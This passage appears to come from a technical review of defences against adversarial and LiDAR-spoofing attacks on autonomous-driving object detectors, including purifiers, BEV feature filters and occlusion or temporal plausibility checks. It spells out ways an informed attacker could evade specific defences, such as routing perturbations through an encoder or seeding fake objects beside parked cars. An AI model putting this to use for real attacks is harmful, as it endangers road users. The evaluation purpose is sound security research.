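where ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls as t grows. A purifier adds noise to the attacked scan in this way and then uses the network to remove it. Suppose an attacker has moved a coordinate by 0.1, in whatever unit the model uses, and ᾱ_t is 0.9. The shift shrinks to 0.095, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The attacked scan and the clean one now look nearly alike, and the network, which has only learned to produce clean scans, should restore something close to the clean one. More noise hides more of the attack, but it also hides more of the car.

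Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to whole street scans in *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection*. Their purifier, LiDARPure, divides the scan into voxels 20 centimetres wide, or pillars 15 centimetres wide, and cleans each one separately. It adds noise in 1,000 small steps and removes it in 50 larger ones. Because the noise erases much of the shape, an encoder also gives the network a summary of each voxel's geometry, computed from the incoming scan.

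LiDARPure was tested on KITTI with 19 kinds of simulated sensor fault, weather and distortion. The voxel version raised PointPillars' AP for cars from 65.5 to 68.0 per cent on average, with the largest gain in snow, from 36.5 to 44.6. The average gains for PointRCNN and PV-RCNN were just under two points. On clean scans, none of the three detectors lost more than 0.3 points. Two older purifiers designed for single objects lowered PointPillars' clean AP much more, from 78.4 per cent to 54.2 with DUP-Net and 59.4 with IF-Defense. This is probably because both remove outlying points, and a distant car may have few others.

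LiDARPure's results don't show whether it can stop an attacker. Cai and colleagues describe their "robust AP" score as the AP of a defence responding to adversarial attacks, but all 19 test conditions are simulated corruptions, such as snow, that don't depend on the detector and aren't optimised to make it fail. They don't report a gray-box test either, although one would have needed little compute. At the reported 1.31 seconds per scan, purifying KITTI's 3,769 validation scans once takes about 82 minutes.

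An attacker who knew about LiDARPure might get past it through the encoder. The encoder reads the attacked scan before any noise has covered the perturbation, and its summary guides the reconstruction, so the perturbation can affect the output without being masked by noise. LiDARPure also cleans each voxel separately, which may be another weakness. A shift of 10 centimetres along one axis moves a point into the next 20-centimetre voxel about half the time, and the purifier then treats the point as part of that voxel. Cai and colleagues conclude from pictures of purified scans that the model should take neighbouring voxels into account.

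A white-box test would have to differentiate through the whole purifier and average over its random noise, as in expectation over transformation. With 40 PGD steps and ten draws per step, the attacker must purify each scan 400 times. At 1.31 seconds each, this takes almost nine minutes per scan and about 23 days for the validation set, not counting backward passes. BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it left its input unchanged, would make the backward passes fast but not the forward ones. A random sample of 200 scans would take about 29 hours, which is feasible for a research group and much more informative than no attack.

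The same running time also makes LiDARPure too slow for a moving car. KITTI's sensor completes ten scans a second, so 13 new scans arrive while an RTX 4090 graphics card purifies one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using LiDARPure in slower applications such as robotics.

In *LiDAR-SPD*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their next purifier against deliberate attacks. It first projects the scan onto a sphere around the sensor and deletes points that an attacker has inserted in occluded regions, where the laser couldn't have reached. A diffusion model then regenerates the scan. According to the abstract, this cut the success rates of various attacks on KITTI by 60 per cent, but it isn't clear from the abstract whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If an attack had succeeded on 80 cars out of 100, a relative cut would leave 32 successes, while a cut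 of 60 percentage points would leave 20.

More importantly, the abstract doesn't describe what the attackers knew about the defence. The deletion step is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so PGD run naively through LiDAR-SPD could fail for that reason alone. An informed attacker could avoid deletion by inserting points only where a laser beam could reach them, or by moving existing points along their own beams. The diffusion model would then have to stop the attack by itself.

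### Filtering the features after sensor fusion

Some evidence supports placing the defence at the BEV map in detectors that compute one. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) attacked several undefended detectors with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the gradient. At a budget of 8, FGSM lowered the nuScenes detection score (NDS) of BEVFormer by 30.6 points and that of BEVFusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR, by 10.0 points. NDS gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, heading, speed and object attributes. The paper traces BEVFormer's weakness to the stages after image feature extraction, where the detector builds the map.

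*BFDM* (Wu, 2025), a master's thesis at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, adds two modules to BEVFusion right after it merges the two sensors' maps. One is a patch-wise non-local-mean filter, which divides the merged map into small windows and replaces each cell's features with a weighted average over its window. The other is an attention module that compares cells across the whole map to restore consistency over longer distances. It includes convolutions of several sizes and uses rotated and flipped versions of the map. BEVFusion's backbone needs no retraining.

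In the classic form of a non-local-mean filter, cells with similar features count for more in the average:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in W} w_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_{j \in W} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{h^2}\right)$$

Here W is the window that contains cell i, and h sets how quickly the weight falls as the difference between features grows. An invented example shows why knowing such a filter helps an attacker. Suppose a window has four cells, each with one feature of value 1, and h is 1.

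- An attacker who ignores the filter raises one cell to 1.8, because that does the most damage to the bare detector. The filter reduces the spike to 1.31 and raises the other three cells to 1.12. Measured as a Euclidean distance over the four cells, the disturbance has fallen from 0.8 to 0.37.
- An attacker who knows the filter raises all four cells to 1.4. This disturbance is also 0.8 in length, but the cells agree with each other, so every average is 1.4 and the filter removes nothing.

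Real attackers can't set the features directly, so they have to find changes to the pixels or points that disturb the map smoothly. Such changes may be harder to find or less harmful than a spike. The difference between white-box and gray-box scores measures how much of the filter's protection remains when the attacker searches for these changes. Ordinary PGD can run this search without BPDA because the formula above is smooth, so gradients can pass through it.

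Wu tested the modules on nuScenes in white-box and gray-box scenarios, using FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The abstract gives scores only for the hardest setting, AutoPGD-20, which the Chinese version of the abstract identifies as white-box.

| | Clean NDS | Clean mAP | NDS under attack | mAP under attack | mAP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 52.80 | 48.67 | 32.17 | 18.99 | 39.0 |
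| BEVFusion with both modules | 57.01 | 56.20 | 51.16 | 44.93 | 79.9 |

The abstract doesn't state whether the attack's gradient passed through the modules. If it did, the defended system keeps four fifths of its mAP against an attacker who knows how it works, which is a strong result. If the attacker differentiated BEVFusion alone and the modules were switched on afterwards, the test was white-box only for the bare detector, and 44.93 is a gray-box score. The abstract also gives no perturbation budgets and no gray-box scores for comparison, so the size of the gap between white-box and gray-box performance is unclear.

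A rise of 7.5 points in clean mAP is also unusual for a defence, since filters usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Wu attributes the rise to regularisation, but a weak baseline could also explain it. BEVFusion's clean NDS is 52.80 in the thesis but 70.9 in a 2026 study, also on nuScenes, so Wu may have used a smaller or less thoroughly trained version. New trainable layers could improve such a detector whether or not they remove perturbations. Training ordinary layers of the same size in the same place would separate the two effects.

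Simple smoothing of the BEV map doesn't seem to be enough. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacked BEVFormer with a camouflage pattern that lowered its mAP from 61.8 to 19.1. Gaussian smoothing of the BEV features lowered mAP both on clean data and under attack, to 48.2 and 12.1 respectively at the heaviest setting. Smoothing the camera images raised mAP under attack to 28.3 at the heaviest setting but lowered it at the two lighter ones. A camouflage pattern covers a large area, so it probably disturbs many neighbouring cells together, much like the second attack in the example above. Wu's filter might do better because it adapts to the features and is followed by an attention module, but the abstract mentions no test against camouflage.

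### Predicting the features from earlier frames

A clean BEV map can also be predicted from earlier frames, which is the basis of the defence in *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Traffic changes little between two camera frames, and the vehicle's own motion is known, so a network can forecast most of the current map without using the current images.

RESBev first compresses the previous map to a grid of 25 by 25 cells, combines it with the vehicle's motion, and predicts the current map p_t. The forecast can't contain a car that has just driven into view, so RESBev then compares it with the map b_t that the detector computes from the current images, which may be under attack. A cross-attention layer picks out the parts of b_t that fit the forecast, and a learned gate α between 0 and 1 determines how much of them to add:

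$$p_t = P(r_{t-1},\, a_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = p_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(p_t,\, b_t)$$

Here a_{t−1} is the vehicle's motion and r_t is the reconstructed map, which is passed to the detection head and used as the starting point for the next forecast. Zhuo and colleagues compared repairing the BEV map, the image features and the final output, and chose the BEV map. With noisy images, the IoU between predicted and real vehicle areas was 31.6 after repairing the BEV map, 16.4 after repairing the image features and 18.7 after repairing the final output.

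On nuScenes, RESBev appears to prevent most of the NDS loss caused by PGD. The attack lowered BEVFormer's NDS from 51.8 to 28.2 without RESBev, but only from 53.3 to 50.2 with it. BEVFusion's NDS fell from 70.9 to 51.1 without RESBev and from 71.7 to 70.7 with it. The scores under attack are averages over budgets of 1, 2 and 4 colour levels out of 255. RESBev slows BEVFormer modestly, from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second.

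Zhuo and colleagues don't state whether the attacks accounted for RESBev. They treat FGSM and PGD as "corruptions" of the camera images, alongside fog, brightness and lost frames, and use all five in training. They then test RESBev on five others that weren't used in training, including the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which uses numerical optimisation to find a damaging change. BEVFormer with RESBev has an NDS of 49.9 under C&W. But C&W can be gray-box like any other attack, so an attack that was left out of training doesn't necessarily account for the defence.

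The detailed scores for a related task, marking the areas that vehicles occupy on the map, suggest that the attacks weren't effective against the defended system. With RESBev and no attack, the map-building networks LSS and SimpleBEV score IoUs of 33.3% and 55.9%, respectively.

| Budget | LSS, FGSM | LSS, PGD | LSS with RESBev, FGSM | LSS with RESBev, PGD | SimpleBEV, PGD | SimpleBEV with RESBev, PGD |
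|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 13.87 | 12.55 | 28.58 | 31.96 | 15.44 | 30.84 |
| 2/255 | 10.06 | 8.93 | 28.47 | 31.34 | 11.25 | 31.68 |
| 4/255 | 6.92 | 6.04 | 28.21 | 31.12 | 8.97 | 32.42 |

Without RESBev, the attacks behave as they should. PGD does more damage than the single step of FGSM, and larger budgets do more damage than smaller ones. With RESBev, FGSM does more damage to LSS than PGD at every budget, and SimpleBEV's score rises as the PGD budget grows. Both are among the warning signs of a poor search. (FGSM and PGD used slightly different losses here, which could explain part of the first sign but not the second.)

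There are two likely explanations. The attacks may have been gray-box, computed on the bare network and then applied to the defended one. PGD fits its perturbation more closely to the bare network than FGSM does, so it could easily lose more of its effect when RESBev is added. Or the attacks may have run through RESBev but followed misleading gradients, for instance because a gate close to zero lets almost no gradient through to the current images. In either case, the scores are upper limits on RESBev's white-box robustness.

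DiffBEV, a diffusion-based method in the same experiments, shows a similar pattern. It scores 25.2 under FGSM, 28.1 under PGD and 29.8 under C&W, even though C&W had the most steps and four times the budget of the other two. *BEVDiffuser* (Ye, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) proposes another diffusion model for BEV maps, guided by the true object layout. Under PGD, BEVFormer reached an NDS of 40.9 with BEVDiffuser and 50.2 with RESBev. Zhuo and colleagues describe BEVDiffuser as a module used only in training, so a white-box test would need a new attack on the retrained weights, as with adversarial training.

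Much of RESBev's protection comes from relying less on the current images. In one comparison, a forecast that ignored them entirely scored 30.1, while methods that merged them with earlier frames scored 20.2 and 22.3. This makes sense when one frame is bad, but a real attacker can alter every frame. A white-box attack on RESBev should therefore search over a whole sequence of images x₁ to x_t:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_t \,\in\, B} L\big(H(r_t),\, y_t\big), \qquad b_s = E(x_s+\delta_s) \ \text{ for } s = 1,\dots,t$$

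where E computes the BEV map from the images and H is the detection head. Small changes to early frames could distort the forecast, which RESBev then uses to decide which parts of later frames to believe.

Zhuo and colleagues tested sequences in which all 50 frames were under attack. With PGD, the IoU of LSS fell only from 31.5 after one frame to 30.8 after 50, which they take as evidence that errors don't build up. The result also shows that RESBev can extract useful information from attacked images, because a forecast alone couldn't keep track of traffic for so long. That would be surprising if the attacker had designed the perturbations to mislead RESBev, but much less so if the target was the network without RESBev.

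### A purifier for LiDAR segmentation

The missing step is easier to see in work on LiDAR segmentation. Segmentation networks label points instead of drawing boxes, so their scores can't be compared with a detector's. Many first convert the scan into a range image, in which each pixel corresponds to a laser direction and stores the measured distance.

Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, clean this image with a small network called DU-AP. It looks for an image Y_r that stays close to the attacked image Y_n but is smoother and more typical of clean scans:

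$$\min_{Y_r}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Y_n - Y_r\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(Y_r) + \mu\,\lVert \nabla_h Y_r\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises jumps between neighbouring pixels, and a small trained network replaces the term R. DU-AP approximates the solution by running five rounds of an iterative solver, and each round forms one layer of the purifier.

On SemanticPOSS, a set of campus scans, PGD lowered the segmentation network's IoU from 52.7 to 36.5 per cent at the middle of three budgets, and DU-AP raised it to 46.0. An adversarially retrained network scored 43.1. DU-AP restored 69 to 74 per cent of the lost IoU on SemanticKITTI, a second dataset, and 57 to 59 per cent on SemanticPOSS. Gkillas and colleagues write that it consistently restores more than 60 per cent, which their SemanticPOSS figures do not support.

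The paper's attack loss includes the segmentation network but not DU-AP, so the test as described is gray-box. The comparison with adversarial retraining may therefore be unfair, since the retrained network faced a white-box attack if the attack was recomputed on its weights. The paper doesn't specify whether it was.

Gkillas and colleagues had already measured the effect of such a mismatch. When they attacked the 3D points and then converted the scan into a range image, the IoU fell only to 44.4 per cent, because the conversion blurred the perturbation. When they redesigned the attack to work on the range image directly, the IoU fell to 36.5 per cent, a drop nearly twice as large. DU-AP also processes the input before it reaches the network, so by the same reasoning it should be tested with an attack that accounts for it.

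### How the purifiers were attacked

The table below covers the five purifiers. BFDM stands for Wu's two modules, and DU-AP is listed for comparison only. The entries for LiDAR-SPD and BFDM are based on their abstracts.

| Purifier | Attacks in the test | Did the attack differentiate through the cleaning? | Did it average out randomness? | Clean accuracy, without → with | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
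| LiDARPure | none, only simulated faults and weather | no attack | no attack | AP for cars 78.4 → 78.3 (PointPillars), 84.4 → 84.2 (PV-RCNN) | about 1.3 s per scan |
| LiDAR-SPD | "various types" | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| BFDM | FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD | not stated, though one version calls the main test white-box | not stated | mAP 48.67 → 56.20 | described as real-time, no figure |
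| RESBev | FGSM, PGD, C&W | not stated | not needed, no random step described | NDS 51.8 → 53.3 (BEVFormer), 70.9 → 71.7 (BEVFusion) | 2.7 → 2.4 frames per second |
| DU-AP (segmentation) | PGD | no, according to the attack formula | not needed, no random step described | not reported | no figure, about 1 per cent more parameters |

Only the diffusion purifiers need so much computation that it could explain the missing white-box test. RESBev adds 18 per cent to BEVFormer's computation per frame, so a single-frame PGD attack through both should take roughly a fifth longer than one on BEVFormer alone. DU-AP would probably add even less time. Both RESBev and DU-AP consist of ordinary network layers, and standard software computes their gradients automatically.

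## Plausibility checks against fake LiDAR objects, and what attackers can physically do

A plausibility check rejects objects in a LiDAR scan that can't be real but, unlike a purifier, doesn't change the scan. Most of these checks target spoofing, in which an attacker adds points to the scan by sending laser pulses to the sensor. The checks rely on spoofing equipment being unable to produce every pattern of points, so testing them requires a threat model that covers what the attacker can physically do as well as what the attacker knows.

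### Knowledge and capability

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing its pulses, so a pulse from another source that arrives at the right moment makes it record a point where there is nothing. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) could reliably add up to 200 such points per scan on a 16-beam sensor. They could control the distance and height of each point and spread the points over at most 10 degrees horizontally.

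These limits play the same part as the 10-centimetre budget for shifted points. Let A contain every group of fake points P that the equipment can produce, and let X ⊕ P be the scan X after the attacker has added them. (Each fake point usually replaces the real one on the same laser beam.) If s is the confidence with which the defended system g reports a car at the chosen place, the white-box attacker looks for

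$$P_{white} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{A}} \; s\big(g(X \oplus P)\big)$$

An attacker's knowledge determines whether they can search g itself or only the bare detector, and their capability determines A. An attacker who can add at most 200 points is still held to that limit even if they know every weight of the detector and the defence. Enlarging A can only help the attacker, because the old options remain available. A check that withstands white-box attacks with 200 points may therefore fail against a gray-box attacker with 1,500.

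Sun and colleagues treat what an attacker knows separately from what an attacker can physically do. Their spoofing attack uses no knowledge of the detector, but they want their defences to withstand an attacker with full access to the detector and the perception software. They place the same limits on the fake LiDAR points in both cases.

### How 60 points can pass for a car

A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead produces about 2,000 points in a KITTI scan and spans about 15 degrees of the horizontal view. An attacker limited to 200 points and 10 degrees can't reproduce that, but 60 points are often enough to make a detector report a car.

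Sun and colleagues traced this to two situations in which a real car has few points, when it is far away and when another object hides most of it. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them directly in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. All three detectors they tested (PointPillars, PointRCNN and the detector in Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software) still detected all of them, nearly always with less than a 10 per cent change in confidence. The same happened with 100 cars from more than 30 metres away. The detectors had learned to recognise cars from few points, but not that a nearby car in clear view should have many.

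An attacker can exploit this without knowing the detector, by copying the points of a hidden car or rendering them from a 3D model. With more than 60 points, such copies fooled all three detectors in over 80 per cent of trials. These trials were mostly digital. The researchers also recorded two traces from their spoofing equipment in the laboratory, with 140 and 47 points, and inserted them into KITTI scans. These succeeded 98 per cent of the time on PointPillars, 88 on Apollo and 75 on PointRCNN. The researchers did not try to aim the equipment at a moving car.

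Retraining on fake cars helped little. When Sun and colleagues added two to every training scan, the attack's success rate fell from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent on PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent on PointRCNN, and AP for the hardest real cars dropped by more than 10 per cent. This makes sense, because a fake car can have the same 60 points as a real car that is partly hidden behind something. To tell them apart, a defence also has to examine the surroundings for an object in front of the points.

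### Free space and laser penetration

CARLO, the first defence by Sun and colleagues, uses two tests to find and delete detected boxes that break the rules of occlusion.

The free-space test divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide, about 600 for a typical car. A cell is free if a laser beam has passed through it on the way to a more distant point. The body of a real car stops most beams, so few cells are free. The beams pass straight through most of a fake one. The test calculates

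$$f = \frac{\text{free cells in the box}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

and treats a high value as a sign of forgery. On KITTI training scans and 600 simulated fakes, the values for real and fake cars did not overlap. But the test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, too long for a busy street.

The faster laser-penetration test takes 5 milliseconds. It considers all the points in the wedge of space that the box occupies as seen from the sensor, and calculates the share that lie behind the box:

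$$g_{pen} = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{points in front of, inside and behind the box}}$$

Suppose 2,000 beams cross the box and each returns a point from inside or behind it. With 200 fake points inside the box, the other 1,800 lie behind it, so the ratio is 0.9. With 1,500 fake points, it falls to 0.25. Points on the ground add noise to the ratio, and errors in the predicted boxes make its values for real and fake cars overlap. CARLO therefore uses this test to classify the clear cases as real or fake and sends only the doubtful ones to the free-space test. The average time is 8.5 milliseconds per car.

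CARLO reduced the average success rate of copied-car attacks to 5.5 per cent. It also deleted a few real cars, all at least 40 metres away. Clean accuracy did not fall, because CARLO removed some of the detector's ordinary false boxes too.

Sun and colleagues then tried Adv-LiDAR, an earlier attack that uses gradients to place fake points. It succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against the undefended Apollo detector and less than 5 per cent of the time when CARLO was added. They call this a white-box test, but the attack did not account for CARLO, so it was a gray-box test of the defended system.

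Their adaptive test did take CARLO into account. The attacker can't do much about the number of free cells, but may be able to make the detector draw a smaller box around the same points. The attack therefore minimises

$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau}\; \mathcal{L}\big(x \oplus V H(\theta,\tau)^T\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{V}_B\big(V H(\theta,\tau)^T\big)$$

where x is the scan as the detector encodes it, V is a group of fake points, H turns it by an angle θ and moves it by a distance τ, the loss 𝓛 is low when the detector reports a car, and 𝓥_B is the volume of the predicted box. The attack didn't break CARLO.

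This is weak evidence, because the search has only two variables. It moves the whole group of points rigidly, and Sun and colleagues say it failed because such a movement barely changes the size of the box. The equipment in their threat model can set the distance of each point separately, so a fuller search would have up to 200 distances to adjust, as well as the choice of beams. It would also target the penetration test, since a box that clearly passes that test never reaches the free-space test. PointPillars would be a good target, because ordinary gradient attacks work well against it.

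Later studies obtained much worse results with CARLO even without an adaptive attack. On KITTI, Xiao and colleagues report that the best earlier defence removed less than 30 per cent of forged cars when they set it to reduce accuracy about as much as their own did. They ran CARLO's two tests separately instead of in sequence. As they describe it, the free-space test also classifies cells by whether they contain points, so it can't distinguish a cell that a beam has crossed from one hidden behind the car's bodywork. If their code does the same, they tested a weaker check than the original.

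### Sequential view fusion

The second defence by Sun and colleagues, sequential view fusion (SVF), builds information about occlusion into the detector. It first projects the scan into the sensor's view, where a hidden car and the object hiding it appear next to each other. A segmentation network then scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, from 0 to 1. SVF attaches these scores to the original points and passes both to an ordinary 3D detector.

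Two existing designs that combine the front view with a top-down or 3D view were as easy to fool as plain PointPillars, because features from the other view dominated their decisions. SVF's separate scoring stage reduced the average success rate of copied cars from 80 to 2.3 per cent. It also lowered accuracy, with AP for moderately difficult cars falling from 76.87 to 74.12 per cent on PointPillars and from 78.58 to 76.56 per cent on PointRCNN.

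The researchers could not run Adv-LiDAR against the whole of SVF, because the attack was built for Apollo and SVF needs retraining. They split the problem in two and asked whether points that fool the detector can also fool the segmentation network. Groups of points that had fooled Apollo received average scores below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew about SVF and moved the fake points to raise their average score:

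$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau}\; -\mathcal{L}_{seg}\big(x \odot V H(\theta,\tau)^T\big)$$

Here ⊙ merges the points into the front view and 𝓛_seg is their average score. No group reached 0.2.

Splitting the problem makes the attacker's task easier in one respect, because the fake points only had to fool the segmentation network and did not also have to look like a car to the detector. They still failed, so if the search was thorough and a detection requires a score well above 0.2, an attack on the complete system should fail too.

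Neither condition is established. The search again had only an angle and a distance to adjust. The 0.73 figure is the average score for real vehicles, not a threshold. The detector receives each point's score as an extra feature and learns how much weight to give it, so many real cars presumably score below average and are still found. The adaptive test shows that these particular movements don't produce convincing points, but it doesn't measure how often an informed attacker would get a fake car past the complete SVF system. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may break both of their defences.

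### Shadow-Catcher and the local objectness predictor

Shadow-Catcher (2021) also relies on occlusion, but it examines the shadow, the region behind an object that the laser can't reach. According to Xiao and colleagues, it calculates an anomaly score from the distances between points and four key lines derived from the predicted box, then compares the score with a fixed threshold. At the strictest threshold in their experiments, PointPillars' clean AP for cars fell from 72.34 to 50.58 per cent. They tested Shadow-Catcher with attacks that didn't take the defence into account, so the comparison is gray-box.

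Xiao and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't separate all fakes from real cars. A real car's point density normally rises as it gets closer. A fake made of 200 points at 6 metres breaks this pattern, but so does a real car at 6 metres that is mostly hidden behind a lorry. Their local objectness predictor (LOP), the second network described earlier, learns the relation between distance and density from labelled scans, with each point's distance as an explicit input. The system keeps a predicted box only if more than a set share B of its pillars pass.

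In most tests, LOP removed at least 70 per cent of the forged cars when the attack was not designed to evade it, and clean AP rose slightly. The first implementation took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per scan, including the detector. A version that checks only relevant pillars added less than 10 milliseconds in Apollo.

The adaptive, white-box attack on LOP described earlier raises the detector's confidence and LOP's score together. The attacker has the same 200 points and may put them anywhere. With a weight λ between the two aims, the objective has the form

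$$\max_{P:\,|P| \le 200}\; s_{det}(X \cup P) + \lambda\, s_{LOP}(X \cup P)$$

The table gives the success rates in per cent. Xiao and colleagues built two versions of LOP, one with PointNet and one with DGCNN, both standard point-cloud networks, and attacked each version separately.

| Detector | Network in LOP | Without LOP | With LOP, B = 0.5 | With LOP, B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | PointNet | 45.61 | 22.17 | 16.17 |
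| PointPillars | DGCNN | 44.78 | 17.11 | 12.53 |
| PointRCNN | PointNet | 8.78 | 5.14 | 4.42 |
| PointRCNN | DGCNN | 8.56 | 3.86 | 3.25 |
| PV-RCNN | PointNet | 12.58 | 6.42 | 5.58 |
| PV-RCNN | DGCNN | 12.53 | 6.58 | 5.83 |

LOP removed 41 to 72 per cent of the forgeries that would otherwise have succeeded. This is still a substantial share, though predictably smaller than in the gray-box tests.

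The low rates for PointRCNN and PV-RCNN reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of LOP. Even without LOP, the attack fooled PointRCNN less than 9 per cent of the time, whereas Sun and colleagues fooled it in over 80 per cent of trials with copies of hidden cars, using far fewer points. Xiao and colleagues chose not to modify the copying attack because it involves no optimisation, but an attacker with full knowledge could start from a copied car and then adjust its points. If copies succeed 80 per cent of the time and LOP removes 70 per cent of them, up to 24 per cent get through, which is more than any figure in the last two columns, though this estimate combines two studies that may count successes differently. An attack without knowledge of LOP may therefore succeed more often than the adaptive one, which would be a sign that the adaptive attack's search was poor.

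A box can have a higher combined score and still fail the check. Suppose a box covers ten pillars, a pillar passes with a score above 0.5, and B is 0.6, so at least seven pillars must pass. One group of fake points gives six pillars a score of 0.95 and four a score of 0.30. The average is 0.69, but the system deletes the box because only six pillars pass. Another group gives seven pillars 0.55 and three 0.10, and the box survives with an average of only 0.42. An attack that maximises the average would select the first group. A better attack would stop rewarding increases in a pillar's score once the pillar has passed.

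The success rate also doesn't capture all the damage. On PV-RCNN, precision for cars fell from 73.12 per cent on clean data to about 28 per cent under the adaptive attack, although only one attempt in eight succeeded. If the number of correct boxes stayed the same, the detector reported about 2.6 times as many boxes as before. Many of the false boxes evidently didn't count as successes. LOP raised precision to between 60 and 64 per cent, still well below the clean figure.

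Xiao and colleagues suggest that LOP survives because the attack's two aims conflict, so points that fool the detector don't look like parts of a real car. That may be right, but LOP would also survive if the search for adversarial points were weak. They call the experiment "a preliminary study", which is fair because it adapts only one attack.

### Consistency over time

A real car doesn't appear out of nowhere. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, use this to detect fake objects without relying on the detector's boxes, which are often inaccurate for pedestrians and cyclists. ADoPT works on the points themselves:

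1. It estimates how each point moved between successive scans by fitting a small neural network to each pair. A penalty keeps neighbouring points moving together, so that fake points can't easily distort the estimate.
2. It moves the points of the last ten scans, about one second of driving, to where they should be now.
3. It merges these predicted points with the new scan, groups all of them into clusters, and discards every cluster that contains a predicted point.
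4. Any remaining cluster is an object without a past. If enough remains, ADoPT reports an attack.

Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on nuScenes with dense fake objects of up to 200 points and sparse ones of up to 64. They compared it with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, which checks the motion of predicted boxes. The figures are percentages of scans in which each method reported an attack.

| Scans | ADoPT | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND |
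|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dense test | 4.5 | 47.2 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| Dense fake car | 97.2 | 48.0 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Dense fake cyclist | 98.3 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 45.8 |
| Dense fake pedestrian | 95.2 | 48.0 | 56.9 | 47.5 |
| Clean, sparse test | 9.3 | 47.9 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| Sparse fake car | 85.4 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 84.2 |

CARLO performs barely better than chance here. One reason is that the table reports results per scan, while CARLO classifies individual boxes. If it wrongly rejects 6 per cent of real objects and each scan contains ten, it raises a false alarm in 46 per cent of clean scans. The 32-beam sensor in nuScenes also returns fewer points than KITTI's, which leaves less evidence of occlusion around each box.

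ADoPT's false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent means about one false alarm every two seconds at ten scans a second. Cho and colleagues also chose different clustering thresholds for the two kinds of attack, at least 17 points for dense fakes and 9 for sparse ones, but a vehicle on the road can't know in advance which kind to expect. The method takes 2.1 seconds per scan. Using coarser data reduces this to 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87 per cent of the accuracy.

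The fake objects in these tests appear in only one scan, and the attack is not adapted to evade ADoPT. This is a serious gap, because a real attacker has to keep the fake object in place for longer. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tracking software behind the detector typically accepts a new object only after six consecutive detections, so it would ignore most one-scan fakes even without a defence.

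Once a fake object is part of the history, the next scan contains predicted points at its position, and ADoPT discards its cluster as harmless. Cho and colleagues propose deleting fake points as soon as ADoPT detects them, so that every new scan is compared with a clean history. The idea is sound, but it depends on detecting the object when it first appears, so an informed attacker would focus on avoiding detection in that first scan. ADoPT misses fakes that touch a real object, because the two form one cluster. An attacker could therefore place the first points against a parked car and then move them into the lane over the following scans. An adaptive test would have to search over such sequences.

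### When the capability limit moves

The 200-point limit comes from one laboratory's equipment and one sensor in 2020. Xiao and colleagues adopted it three years later. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025) assume 150 points and describe that number as far below what recent attacks have achieved.

Sun and colleagues write that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points, arguably no software could tell the fake car from a real one, and the vehicle should brake. The penetration test illustrates this, because each additional fake point removes one from behind the box, and the evidence of forgery gradually disappears as the equipment improves. A robust evaluation design would report how the success rate grows with the number of points, up to and beyond the current limit.

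The sensors have changed too. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDARs. Five of the six classed as new-generation randomise the timing of their pulses, while none of the three first-generation models does. Random timing makes it harder for an attacker to time a fake pulse correctly. Some sensors also use fingerprinting, which marks their own pulses so that they can reject others. A spoofer may therefore be able to add thousands of points to one sensor's scans but control hardly any in another's. Sato and colleagues (2024) measured newer LiDARs and spoofers. An evaluation should take its limits on the attacker from measurements like these, made on the sensor the vehicle carries, not from the 16-beam model of 2020.

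*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) reports that recent spoofing equipment can also hide a real car by disturbing every point in a frustum, the wedge of space covered by neighbouring beams. The paper states the attacker's knowledge and capability separately. The attacker can query the detector's output but has no access to its weights, and can remove points or move them along their own beams within a limited region. In simulations on KITTI, disturbing the most important frustums, each one degree wide, reduced PointPillars' recall for nearby cars to zero with a budget of 30, compared with 50 when the frustums were chosen at random.

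CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and LOP can't stop attacks that hide a real car, whatever the attacker knows about them, because they work by deleting suspicious boxes and a hidden car has no box. ADoPT looks for objects that are missing from earlier frames. To detect hiding, it would need to look for earlier objects that have disappeared, an extension that Cho and colleagues leave for future work. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues justified the focus on fake cars by arguing that hiding a real one requires a physical object on the road, which the attacker can use only once and can't aim at a chosen victim. Spoofers that remove points weaken that argument. You and colleagues consider hiding the more dangerous attack because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

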